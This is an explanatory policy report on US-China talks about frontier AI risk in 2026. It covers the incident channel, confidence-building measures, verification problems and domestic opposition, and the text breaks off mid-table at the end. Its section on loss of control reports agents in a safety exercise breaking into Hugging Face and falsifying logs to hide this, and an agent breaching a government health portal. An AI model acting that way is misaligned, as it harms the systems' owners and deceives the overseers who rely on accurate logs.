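# US-China dialogue on frontier AI risk: building confidence and ordering the steps

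## What the talks are about and how confidence-building works

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open an incident channel, through which either would warn the other of a serious AI incident. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements together, and they are nearly identical apart from the name. In both, the governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" but set no limit on what either country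 may build.

The promise is modest because the two governments had very little to build on. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, a veteran US diplomat recalled earlier efforts that turned into airings of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. Rivals in this position usually begin with small steps that make each side easier for the other to understand, and they choose those steps based on the danger they have in mind.

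### Four risks that cross the border

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators did not ask for and they fail to stop it in time. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, described two lesser cases from 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that if an agent broke into websites in either country, one government would probably warn the other. One country cannot deal with this risk alone, because it can regulate only its own laboratories, while an agent with internet access can do damage anywhere.

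Criminals and terrorists could also misuse a system that works as designed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, has named the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible subject, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. National safeguards fail here because someone refused by an American model can turn to a Chinese model of similar ability, or vice versa. Some evidence suggests that experts in both countries see the same danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the American developer Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's.

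A third danger is that a government mistakes an AI-driven cyberattack for an attack by another state. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but neither the hospital's staff nor, for some time, their government could tell which had happened. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* adds the case of a compromised system that strikes critical infrastructure in several countries at once. A targeted country cannot determine alone who launched the attack or whether it was intentional, because much of the evidence is in the country where it began. A guilty government would also deny involvement, so a denial is worth little without evidence.

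The remaining risk is AI in military decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their adversaries. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* describes how one failure could escalate. An AI-enabled platform does harm, the other side retaliates with its own AI-enabled platforms, and each response creates another chance of failure. Restraint has to be mutual, because a country that slows its decisions while its rival speeds up may think it has only handicapped itself. There is less evidence for this risk than for loss of control. Liao says that concrete scenarios of an AI error starting or widening a war are still lacking, and he wants governments to work them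 out in advance.

### Confidence-building measures and arms control

A confidence-building measure makes a rival's conduct or intentions easier to read without limiting its main capabilities, whereas arms control limits those capabilities. Under an arms control agreement, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles. Under the confidence-building provisions of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states agreed only to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. They did not have to cut their forces, but a neighbour that saw troops moving toward its border had a way to tell an exercise from an invasion.

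Such measures usually fall into four kinds.

- A declaration is standing information that a state gives about itself. In AI, each government could describe the tests that its developers must run before they release a powerful model.
- Notification concerns particular events. The incident channel belongs here, since its whole purpose is to pass on news of something that has gone wrong.
- Observation lets the other side watch. American and Chinese specialists might attend each other's tests of whether an AI agent stays inside the computer environment set up for it.
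- A constraint restricts how a state uses something that it keeps. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

That last understanding is less firm than it sounds, because no written statement released after the talks contains it, according to VOA. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency attributed a more general statement to Xi at the meeting, that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

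Constraints are closest to arms control, and some American critics worry that one will lead to the other. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels because they would not hold back American developers, but warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. A rule about who must approve a missile launch leaves both countries free to build better models, whereas a joint slowdown of frontier development would restrict them and would count as arms control whatever diplomats called it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to discuss such a slowdown. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, asked for less ambitious talks that would lay the groundwork for a common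 understanding without negotiating specific outcomes.

The United States and China have some experience with more limited talks. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea, as their model. They conclude that the two countries can keep such talks going when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and each side gets something practical or strategic out of them.

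### Why each side's precautions alarm the other

The theory behind confidence-building starts from the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. A state that feels unsafe arms itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the arms are for defence, so it arms as well, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the tools for the two look alike. Whether AI makes attack or defence easier is an open question, but the tools do look alike, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair also finds them for an intruder.

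Computer chips are a current example. On 16 November 2026, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent's reasoning, reported in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, is defensive. He argues that a technological lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use. He also said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the chips still open to them because China is building its own supply. Building that supply is also a sensible precaution for a country that expects to lose access, and it gives Washington another reason to guard its lead.

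Confidence-building can reduce misreadings between the two governments, but it will not end their contest for AI leadership, which both pursue openly. In McGuire's account, the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has a reason to stop. Sharing more information can still keep an accident in the race from being mistaken for an attack, even if the two governments do not trust each other's larger aims.

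### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping a commitment. Cold War arms control relied heavily on national technical means, which are the satellites, seismometers and other tools a state uses to monitor a rival from outside the rival's territory. These tools suited missile silos, which are large, slow to build and fixed in place.

A trained AI model is a file. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would take up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original unchanged, so a government that promised to delete a dangerous model could keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that no copy existed.

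The purpose of AI systems is as hard to establish as their number. An inspector who found an intercontinental missile knew what it was for, but racks of chips in a data centre may be training a system for customer service, drug design or planning cyber operations, and a single general-purpose model may serve all three. To find out, the inspector would need to examine the model and its training closely, and would learn commercial secrets and the model's weaknesses. Each side therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse inspection as well as a dishonest one. Large data centres and their power supply are still visible from outside, which allows some checking, but they reveal how much computing power a country has and very little about how the country uses it.

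This matters less for the early steps. If one government warns the other about a runaway agent, the second government can search its own networks for it without access to foreign laboratories.

### Three tracks of diplomacy

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, who can commit their governments but speak under instructions and on the record. Track 2 talks are between people outside government, such as academics, retired officers and company scientists. They cannot commit their governments, but they can test an idea without a minister having to disown it later. Track 1.5 talks bring both groups together in a private capacity, so an idea can reach a ministry before it becomes anyone's position.

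The AI dialogue is Track 1. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, placed it under the existing economic and trade consultations, with Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent in the lead. Trade officials have authority and a working relationship, but testing AI models is not their job. Much of the relevant knowledge is in companies and research institutes, which is a practical reason to run the other tracks alongside the official one.

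### What each government says it wants

Washington wants to stay ahead in AI while avoiding accidents. In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also told his audience to be realistic about the differences between the countries.

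American negotiators can discuss accidents and warnings, but nothing Trump has said in public gives them room to discuss limits on American companies. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). That month he also dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but said of the technology that "we have to watch it".

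Beijing's stated aim is to keep AI under human control. Xi said so at the White House in September and again in Shenzhen. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" and asked for mutual respect, reciprocity and a central role for the United Nations in governing AI. That UN role conflicts with Trump's rejection of global AI regulation, reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

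China also rejects calls to slow development. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made such a call in September, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported Guo's answer that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-backed newspaper Global Times went further and called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Amodei had paired his appeal with a demand for tighter chip export controls on China, which gave the suspicion some basis. Chinese officials object to such controls when safety is the justification, and *Китай отговори*, from the Bulgarian outlet Vesti.bg, reports their warning against using safety fears to excuse unilateral trade barriers.

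Beijing does appear to recognize the risks. Mint reports that China's cyberspace regulator has updated its AI safety framework, which covers larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks and the possibility that humans lose control of the technology. Chinese leaders regulate AI strictly at home but, according to Vesti.bg, are not ready to accept outside limits on its development.

The two governments' aims overlap more than their rhetoric suggests. Both want humans in charge of AI and have agreed to warn each other of incidents, and neither wants to slow AI development. They disagree most sharply over chips, where many in Beijing see an American precaution as proof that safety is a pretext. If the talks had to settle the chip dispute first, they would probably never reach safety. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests starting with how each country sees the risks and what it can do about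 them within its own system.

### The order of the steps

The possible steps differ in cost and in how much they depend on earlier ones. Triolo points out, for example, that before an incident channel can work, both governments need domestic rules that oblige AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed notification threshold, the level of severity at which a government must or may use the channel. The two presidents announced the channel first, so the real sequence has already departed from the logical one, which runs as follows:

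1. Each government prepares at home, answers the domestic case against talks and decides what it may say.
2. Private contacts establish whether the other side is interested, at little cost if it is not.
3. Each side makes small reciprocal gestures, steps taken without a prior bargain in the hope that the other will answer in kind.
4. The governments set up the incident channel and rehearse its use.
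5. They adopt commitments that need little verification.
6. Formal negotiation follows, on subjects where the earlier steps have shown that an agreement could hold.

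## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI since 2023

The first official US-China talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, and the two governments never held a second round. The AI dialogue of 2026 is a new arrangement with different officials in charge. Several summit statements also touch on AI. Both governments published some of these in matching words, while others are based on what one minister told a television interviewer. An official preparing the next meeting needs to tell these apart, because a counterpart can easily disown a commitment that his government never put in writing.

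### Woodside and the single Geneva round

In early November 2023, the United States and China were among 28 countries that, with the European Union, joined the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious harm. Two weeks later, on 15 November, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to take up the subject directly. The White House wrote in its published summary of the meeting that they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. Beijing listed a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the results.

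The South China Morning Post had reported a few days earlier that the presidents would go further and pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. Neither government announced such a pledge. They did agree to restore military contacts, which China had cut in August 2022 after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

The first talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after the agreement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi had agreed in January to hold them in the spring. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

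The two governments issued no joint statement after the talks. The White House called the discussion candid and constructive and said the US delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its delegation had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. Neither government announced a date for another round, and none had taken place by the time Biden left office in January 2025.

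The choice of delegates probably contributed to this. Washington sent specialists in technology policy, while Yang was responsible for the whole relationship with the United States, in which export controls were already a leading Chinese grievance. His delegation was therefore likely to raise chips whatever was on the agenda. The talks also had no fixed schedule, so nobody had to explain why there was no second round.

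### Two UN resolutions and the Lima statement

The two governments found it easier to cooperate at the United Nations. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI without a vote, and China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored.

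Each resolution reflected its sponsor's priorities. The American text focused on safeguards throughout the life of an AI system. China used its resolution to ask states to provide a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, language that Beijing also uses when it objects to export controls. Washington could accept that language because General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and because both texts covered only non-military AI. The exchange showed that either government would let the other take credit for a text if accepting it required few concessions, but it created no duties between the two.

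At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. On nuclear weapons, Washington obtained something it had publicly asked China for. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to match it.

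Both governments put the sentence in their readouts, which makes it the firmest US-China statement on military AI so far. It covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the warning systems and intelligence analysis that inform it, where an AI error could mislead the human who decides. The two sides announced no further talks to work out what the sentence means, and the US administration that negotiated it left office nine weeks later.

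The two governments added little to their agreements on AI in the first year of Trump's second term. Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and according to Beijing's readout, Xi named AI as one of several areas where the two countries could cooperate. The meeting was mainly about a trade truce that their negotiators had prepared in Kuala Lumpur. The same negotiators later took over the AI talks.

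### From the Beijing summit to a first round in New York

Trump travelled to Beijing in mid-May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the two governments agreed after the summit to a new round of official talks on AI safety. He linked the renewed interest to Anthropic's April release of Mythos, a model unusually capable at cyberattacks, which had raised concern in both countries. By July the governments had announced few details.

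This agreement barely appears in the American account of the summit. The White House issued its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), on 17 May. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, an agency summary of the fact sheet, lists new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and yearly farm purchases of at least $17 billion, but no item on AI. The presidents may have agreed only in principle, or Washington may have considered the aircraft more newsworthy.

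The summit did give officials a timetable. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) described the Beijing meeting as probably the first of four between Trump and Xi that year. Xi was due in Washington in September, and before the end of the year China was to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting and the United States the G20 summit. After Geneva, by contrast, the two countries' presidents did not meet for six months.

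The first round of the new talks took place just before Xi's visit. Bessent and He Lifeng co-chaired it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* places the economic teams' consultations in New York. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) dates the pre-summit meetings to the weekend of 19 and 20 September and reports that Bessent focused on creating the incident channel.

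China's commerce ministry confirmed the meeting on 24 September. Its spokesman, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. He listed each trade result, from tariff cuts to the extension of the Kuala Lumpur arrangements, but mentioned AI in a single sentence. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) put AI in its headline, but its summary used "candid, in-depth and constructive" to describe the exchanges on economic and trade issues.

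By calling this the first dialogue, the ministry excluded the Geneva talks and started a new series. The new lead officials far outrank the delegates who met in Geneva, but the AI talks now depend on the state of trade relations. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, but Mint reports that the two governments extended it by two months, which would take it to about 10 January 2027.

### The two September texts, line by line

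Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. In talks with Trump on the 24th, he proposed that the two countries continue the AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The White House released its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight on the 25th. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) followed early the next morning, Washington time.

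Each is one government's own list of results, not a signed agreement. The American wording below comes from the reprint in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese Foreign Ministry, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the list | Under a heading about making the world safer for Americans | Seventh of eight points, after drug enforcement |
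| Creation of the talks | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
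| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" | Nothing |

The shared wording almost certainly comes from a common draft. Translation may explain some of the differences, but it cannot explain the missing line on terminology.

In the American version the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese version the two sides have agreed to create it. The difference has little practical effect, since both governments wrote of a "next" exchange and so evidently counted the New York meeting as the first. Both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish a channel, so it did not yet exist on 26 September, and neither set a date for opening it.

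The two deadlines differ slightly. Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* also gives the American deadline as "by November", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the date of the next round as "in November". A meeting in October would fit only the American wording. A meeting in late November would fit the Chinese wording, but it would fit the American one only if "by November" means before the month ends. No one seems to have made an issue of the difference.

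More important details are missing from both texts. Neither government named the officials responsible for the channel or defined an incident, and Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

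Two neighbouring items in the lists also bear on AI. The White House recorded that Trump had advocated arms control negotiations among the United States, Russia and China. The Chinese ministry left this out, which suggests that Beijing did not regard it as a point of agreement. The ministry did report that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". An AI incident involving armed forces could fall under either that memorandum or the AI channel, and the published texts do not specify which.

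Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit but thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That judgement seems fair for AI, since the governments gained a forum and a promise of a warning line but left almost every operating detail for later.

### The dispute over "super intelligence"

On 22 September, shortly before Xi arrived, Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. After their talks he wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The White House then listed the term as something the two leaders had agreed on.

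Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's description of the conversation, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. The report says that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked about it on 26 September, answered that China attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". The state news agency Xinhua presented the name as an American decision in *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson also said that AI was still developing and that the parties could "seek consensus" as it did, which implies that they had not reached one.

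The reply skilfully avoided contradicting Trump in public a day after a state visit, while leaving China free to keep using the term "AI", as its officials have done since. If Beijing had insisted on a correction, the two sides might have spent the following weeks arguing about a name.

The wording still poses a practical problem. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses humans in nearly every field. By that definition, the two governments would have nothing to report through a channel for "SI incidents". Trump plainly means AI in general, but the White House defined the term only as describing "the applicable emerging technologies", without saying which ones those are. An official who preferred to stay silent about a serious incident could argue that the agreement didn't cover it because the model involved was fairly ordinary. The two governments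 can avoid this by listing the kinds of event that count, whatever they call the technology.

The episode also helps in interpreting later announcements. Within hours of the summit, Washington published an agreement between the presidents that Beijing declined to confirm. Something similar happened in Shenzhen two months later, on a more serious subject.

### Shenzhen: an American account and a Chinese one

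Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside the APEC leaders' meeting. Xi called for human control of AI as part of an appeal for closer coordination against safety risks, according to Xinhua's account, carried by Global Times (2026). Xinhua did not present this as a joint commitment, and it could apply to civilian as well as military AI. The Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting contained no specific limits on military systems either, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz).

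The account of the military agreement comes from Bessent, who described it on the American business channel CNBC the next day. He gave three versions, which differ in meaning. In the first, quoted by The Straits Times, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the last would cover only the launch of a major operation, so a commander could approve an attack and leave every later decision to machines.

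VOA reported that the agreement appears in no written statement, which leaves three possibilities. Xi may have privately accepted a specific rule that China did not wish to publish. He may have heard Trump or Bessent propose one and raised no objection. Or he may have spoken about human control in general, as in the Chinese account, and Bessent may have described this as a rule about military operations.

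There is some reason to believe Bessent. He leads Washington's relations with China and had travelled with Trump to Asia. China had also accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons at Lima, so a wider version would not have been a complete reversal. In September, however, the White House announced a common term that China never adopted. Trump's remarks add to the uncertainty. He told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, yet in a speech in Shenzhen he rejected any "globalist regulation". On balance, the evidence suggests that the two governments share a sentiment about human control, but it is too thin to show that China made a commitment on conventional military operations.

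Even if Xi did agree, the two governments would still have to decide what the pledge requires. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not decided which operations count as major, and that neither has explained how it would monitor compliance. It is also unclear whether anyone could verify such a pledge.

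The Lima agreement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the same sentence about it. By Bessent's account, the Shenzhen agreement is broader, but it has no published sentence that a Chinese official would have to defend. An American negotiator who cites it in a later meeting can expect Chinese officials to reply that China supports human control of AI, and perhaps to say nothing more.

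### The round planned for 27 November

Each side had indicated beforehand what it wanted from the second round. In early October, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which cited people on the Chinese negotiating side. According to them, time had been short in September, and the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The piece identified three directions for the talks.

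- The two sides could agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and what model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control.
- They could settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should follow if one of them fails to report.
- They could give AI a place in wider US-China exchanges, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for other countries.

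Bessent's list, from his New York speech of 10 November, overlapped with the Chinese list on incidents because he mentioned a direct channel for alerts, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His plan to compare testing methods has no counterpart in the Chinese account's three directions, and he did not mention other countries. The two lists suggest that reporting rules were the most likely subject for early progress. The Chinese interest in penalties for failing to report is surprising because Beijing strongly resists outside constraints on AI.

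United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and that their teams had held several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. On 24 November, a caption in the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. The caption accompanied an essay by Gilad Abiri, who argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

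A search of official and wire reports up to early December 2026 found no confirmation that the round scheduled for 27 November took place. Officials may have met without announcing it, or moved the date by a few days. But both governments published accounts of the Geneva talks within about a day, and Chinese state media reported the New York round almost at once, so silence after a meeting would be a change of practice. A postponement fits the evidence at least as well as an unannounced meeting. Two Chinese ministries had objected to the November chip rules, but nothing on the public record connects that dispute to the missing announcement.

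### What is written, what is reported and what is operating

The results since 2023 fall into very different categories once their form is separated from the way leaders described them.

| Result | Status of the text | Operating by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (Lima, 2024) | Written, in both governments' readouts | No procedure announced |
| AI dialogue | Written, in both September texts | One round confirmed; the second unconfirmed |
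| Incident channel | Written, in both September texts | No public sign that it has opened |
| Military crisis memorandum | Written, as an intention to conclude one | No public sign that it has been concluded |
| "Super intelligence" as a common term | Written by Washington only | In American use only |
| Human involvement in major military operations (Shenzhen) | Reported by Bessent only | No terms published |

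Only the dialogue has demonstrably met, and only once in its new form. The incident channel is further along than the Shenzhen understanding because China has publicly committed to it and American officials can ask when it will open. They would need to obtain a text of the Shenzhen understanding before they could raise similar questions about it.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, which Xi has said he intends to attend. If both governments published one identically worded sentence on military operations, the Shenzhen understanding would meet the standard set in Lima. If the two presidents again leave Bessent and the Chinese state media to describe the meeting separately, trade negotiators will have only a few weeks to clarify what was agreed before the trade truce expires.

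## Answering the case against talks and building support at home

Bessent and He Lifeng can promise each other only what their governments will carry out. Bessent needs Congress, other departments and a few AI companies to go along. He Lifeng has no opposition party to win over, but he depends on ministries with different priorities and on a security service that sees foreign AI as a threat.

American opinion on the talks does not follow party lines. Semafor's *Debatable* collected senators' views after the May summit. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, wanted a dialogue to set some common parameters. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to one but wanted details first. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner".

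### What American critics fear

China is behind in frontier AI, so it gains from anything that slows the leader. Beijing could keep a dialogue going to encourage American caution while its own laboratories worked at full speed. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, told a forum in September that "you cannot do safety from second place." Researchers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) believe that the first company to build AI that improves itself could pull too far ahead for anyone to catch. If they are right, the United States could lose its whole advantage through a delay of a few months.

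The best reply to this objection is that the September texts impose no limits. American laboratories can keep training models while officials meet, and a warning about a runaway agent takes very little time to send. But if the talks turn to a joint slowdown, the objection applies in full, because the leading country would give up more than the one behind it.

Critics also expect Beijing to use the talks against export controls. China raised those controls in Geneva in 2024, and the AI dialogue is now part of the trade consultations, where the same negotiators can easily exchange one concession for another. The United States has already linked technology controls to trade talks. In July 2025, the Trump administration was easing its controls as it looked for leverage in those talks, and had just approved sales of some Nvidia chips to China, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era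 AI rule* (2025). In November 2026 Trump told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." American media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

However, the talks have not frozen export policy, since the Commerce Department issued a major new restriction three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The talks may still have delayed other measures, because outsiders rarely learn what officials postpone.

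A third worry is that talks would expose secrets. Blumenthal thought they would probably involve theft of intellectual property. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House hearing in June 2026 that China acquires technology through academic collaboration as well as hacking and investment, according to Mangalorean's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. Lawmakers at the hearing also cited reports that the Chinese company Alibaba had targeted Anthropic with distillation, the training of a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one. Safety work can also reveal secrets. A full report on how an agent escaped would describe the weak points in a laboratory's defences, and a good test for cyberattack skills shows how to elicit them.

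Former officials answer that information flows both ways. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going". Hacking and distillation also do not depend on talks. These arguments are a good defence of meetings about risk and of short warnings, but a weaker one of the exchange of testing methods that Bessent has proposed, since that would hand over practical knowledge. Triolo told VOA that even the incident channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

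Finally, the United States might keep promises that China breaks. Before the September summit, senior American officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times. An American company that broke an agreement would risk exposure by employees, reporters and the courts, while a Chinese company would face much less scrutiny. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then violated it with a large secret weapons programme.

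Washington can reduce this risk by promising only what it would be content to do alone. It has good reason to warn China about an American AI agent loose in Chinese networks even if China never does the same, because the warning might prevent retaliation. The objection is harder to answer politically. If Washington reported American companies' failures to Beijing every few months and received nothing in return, members of Congress would reasonably ask what the channel was for.

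### What Chinese critics fear

Chinese officials suspect that American safety talk is a way of containing China. State Security Minister Chen Yixin made this argument in an article of 13 September 2026, which Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) summarized. He warned that countries that lead in AI may cite national security to justify restricting technology, and may also try to dominate industry standards and keep their systems closed. Amodei pairs a slowdown with tighter chip controls, which gives Chen's argument some support.

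Refusing to talk would not get China more chips. Washington has tightened its chip controls whether or not the two governments were talking, and an exchange of warnings would not bind Chinese developers to American standards. Chinese critics are still right to be suspicious of any American proposal that would lock in the existing gap. A freeze on the most capable models, for example, would keep the United States ahead for as long as it lasted.

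The other Chinese fear is that openness exposes weaknesses. Chen described foreign intelligence agencies using AI to gather state data and trade secrets, and a candid report on a Chinese laboratory's failure would help them. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, concluded that China will never trade "data sovereignty and political security" for international safety agreements, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report.

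A Chinese official who favours talks can answer that a warning need not include internal data. He can add that China learns about American failures in return, and that American companies have had the more serious known incidents. But Chu's remarks in San Francisco would make his job harder, because she went on to ask whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That may persuade a sceptical senator, but it also confirms what the security services in Beijing already believe. Officials who defend the talks at home should assume that the other government will read what they say.

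### Putnam's two-level game

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that negotiators bargain at two tables at once, one with a foreign counterpart and the other with the legislators, agencies and interest groups whose consent they need at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win this consent a "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap. An agency's consent matters even when it has no vote, because it can often kill an agreement it dislikes by failing to carry it out.

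In this invented example, any one of three groups in each capital can block a deal. They are the Treasury, Congress and the AI companies in Washington, and the commerce ministry, the security ministry and the AI companies in Beijing.

| Invented deal | Washington | Beijing |
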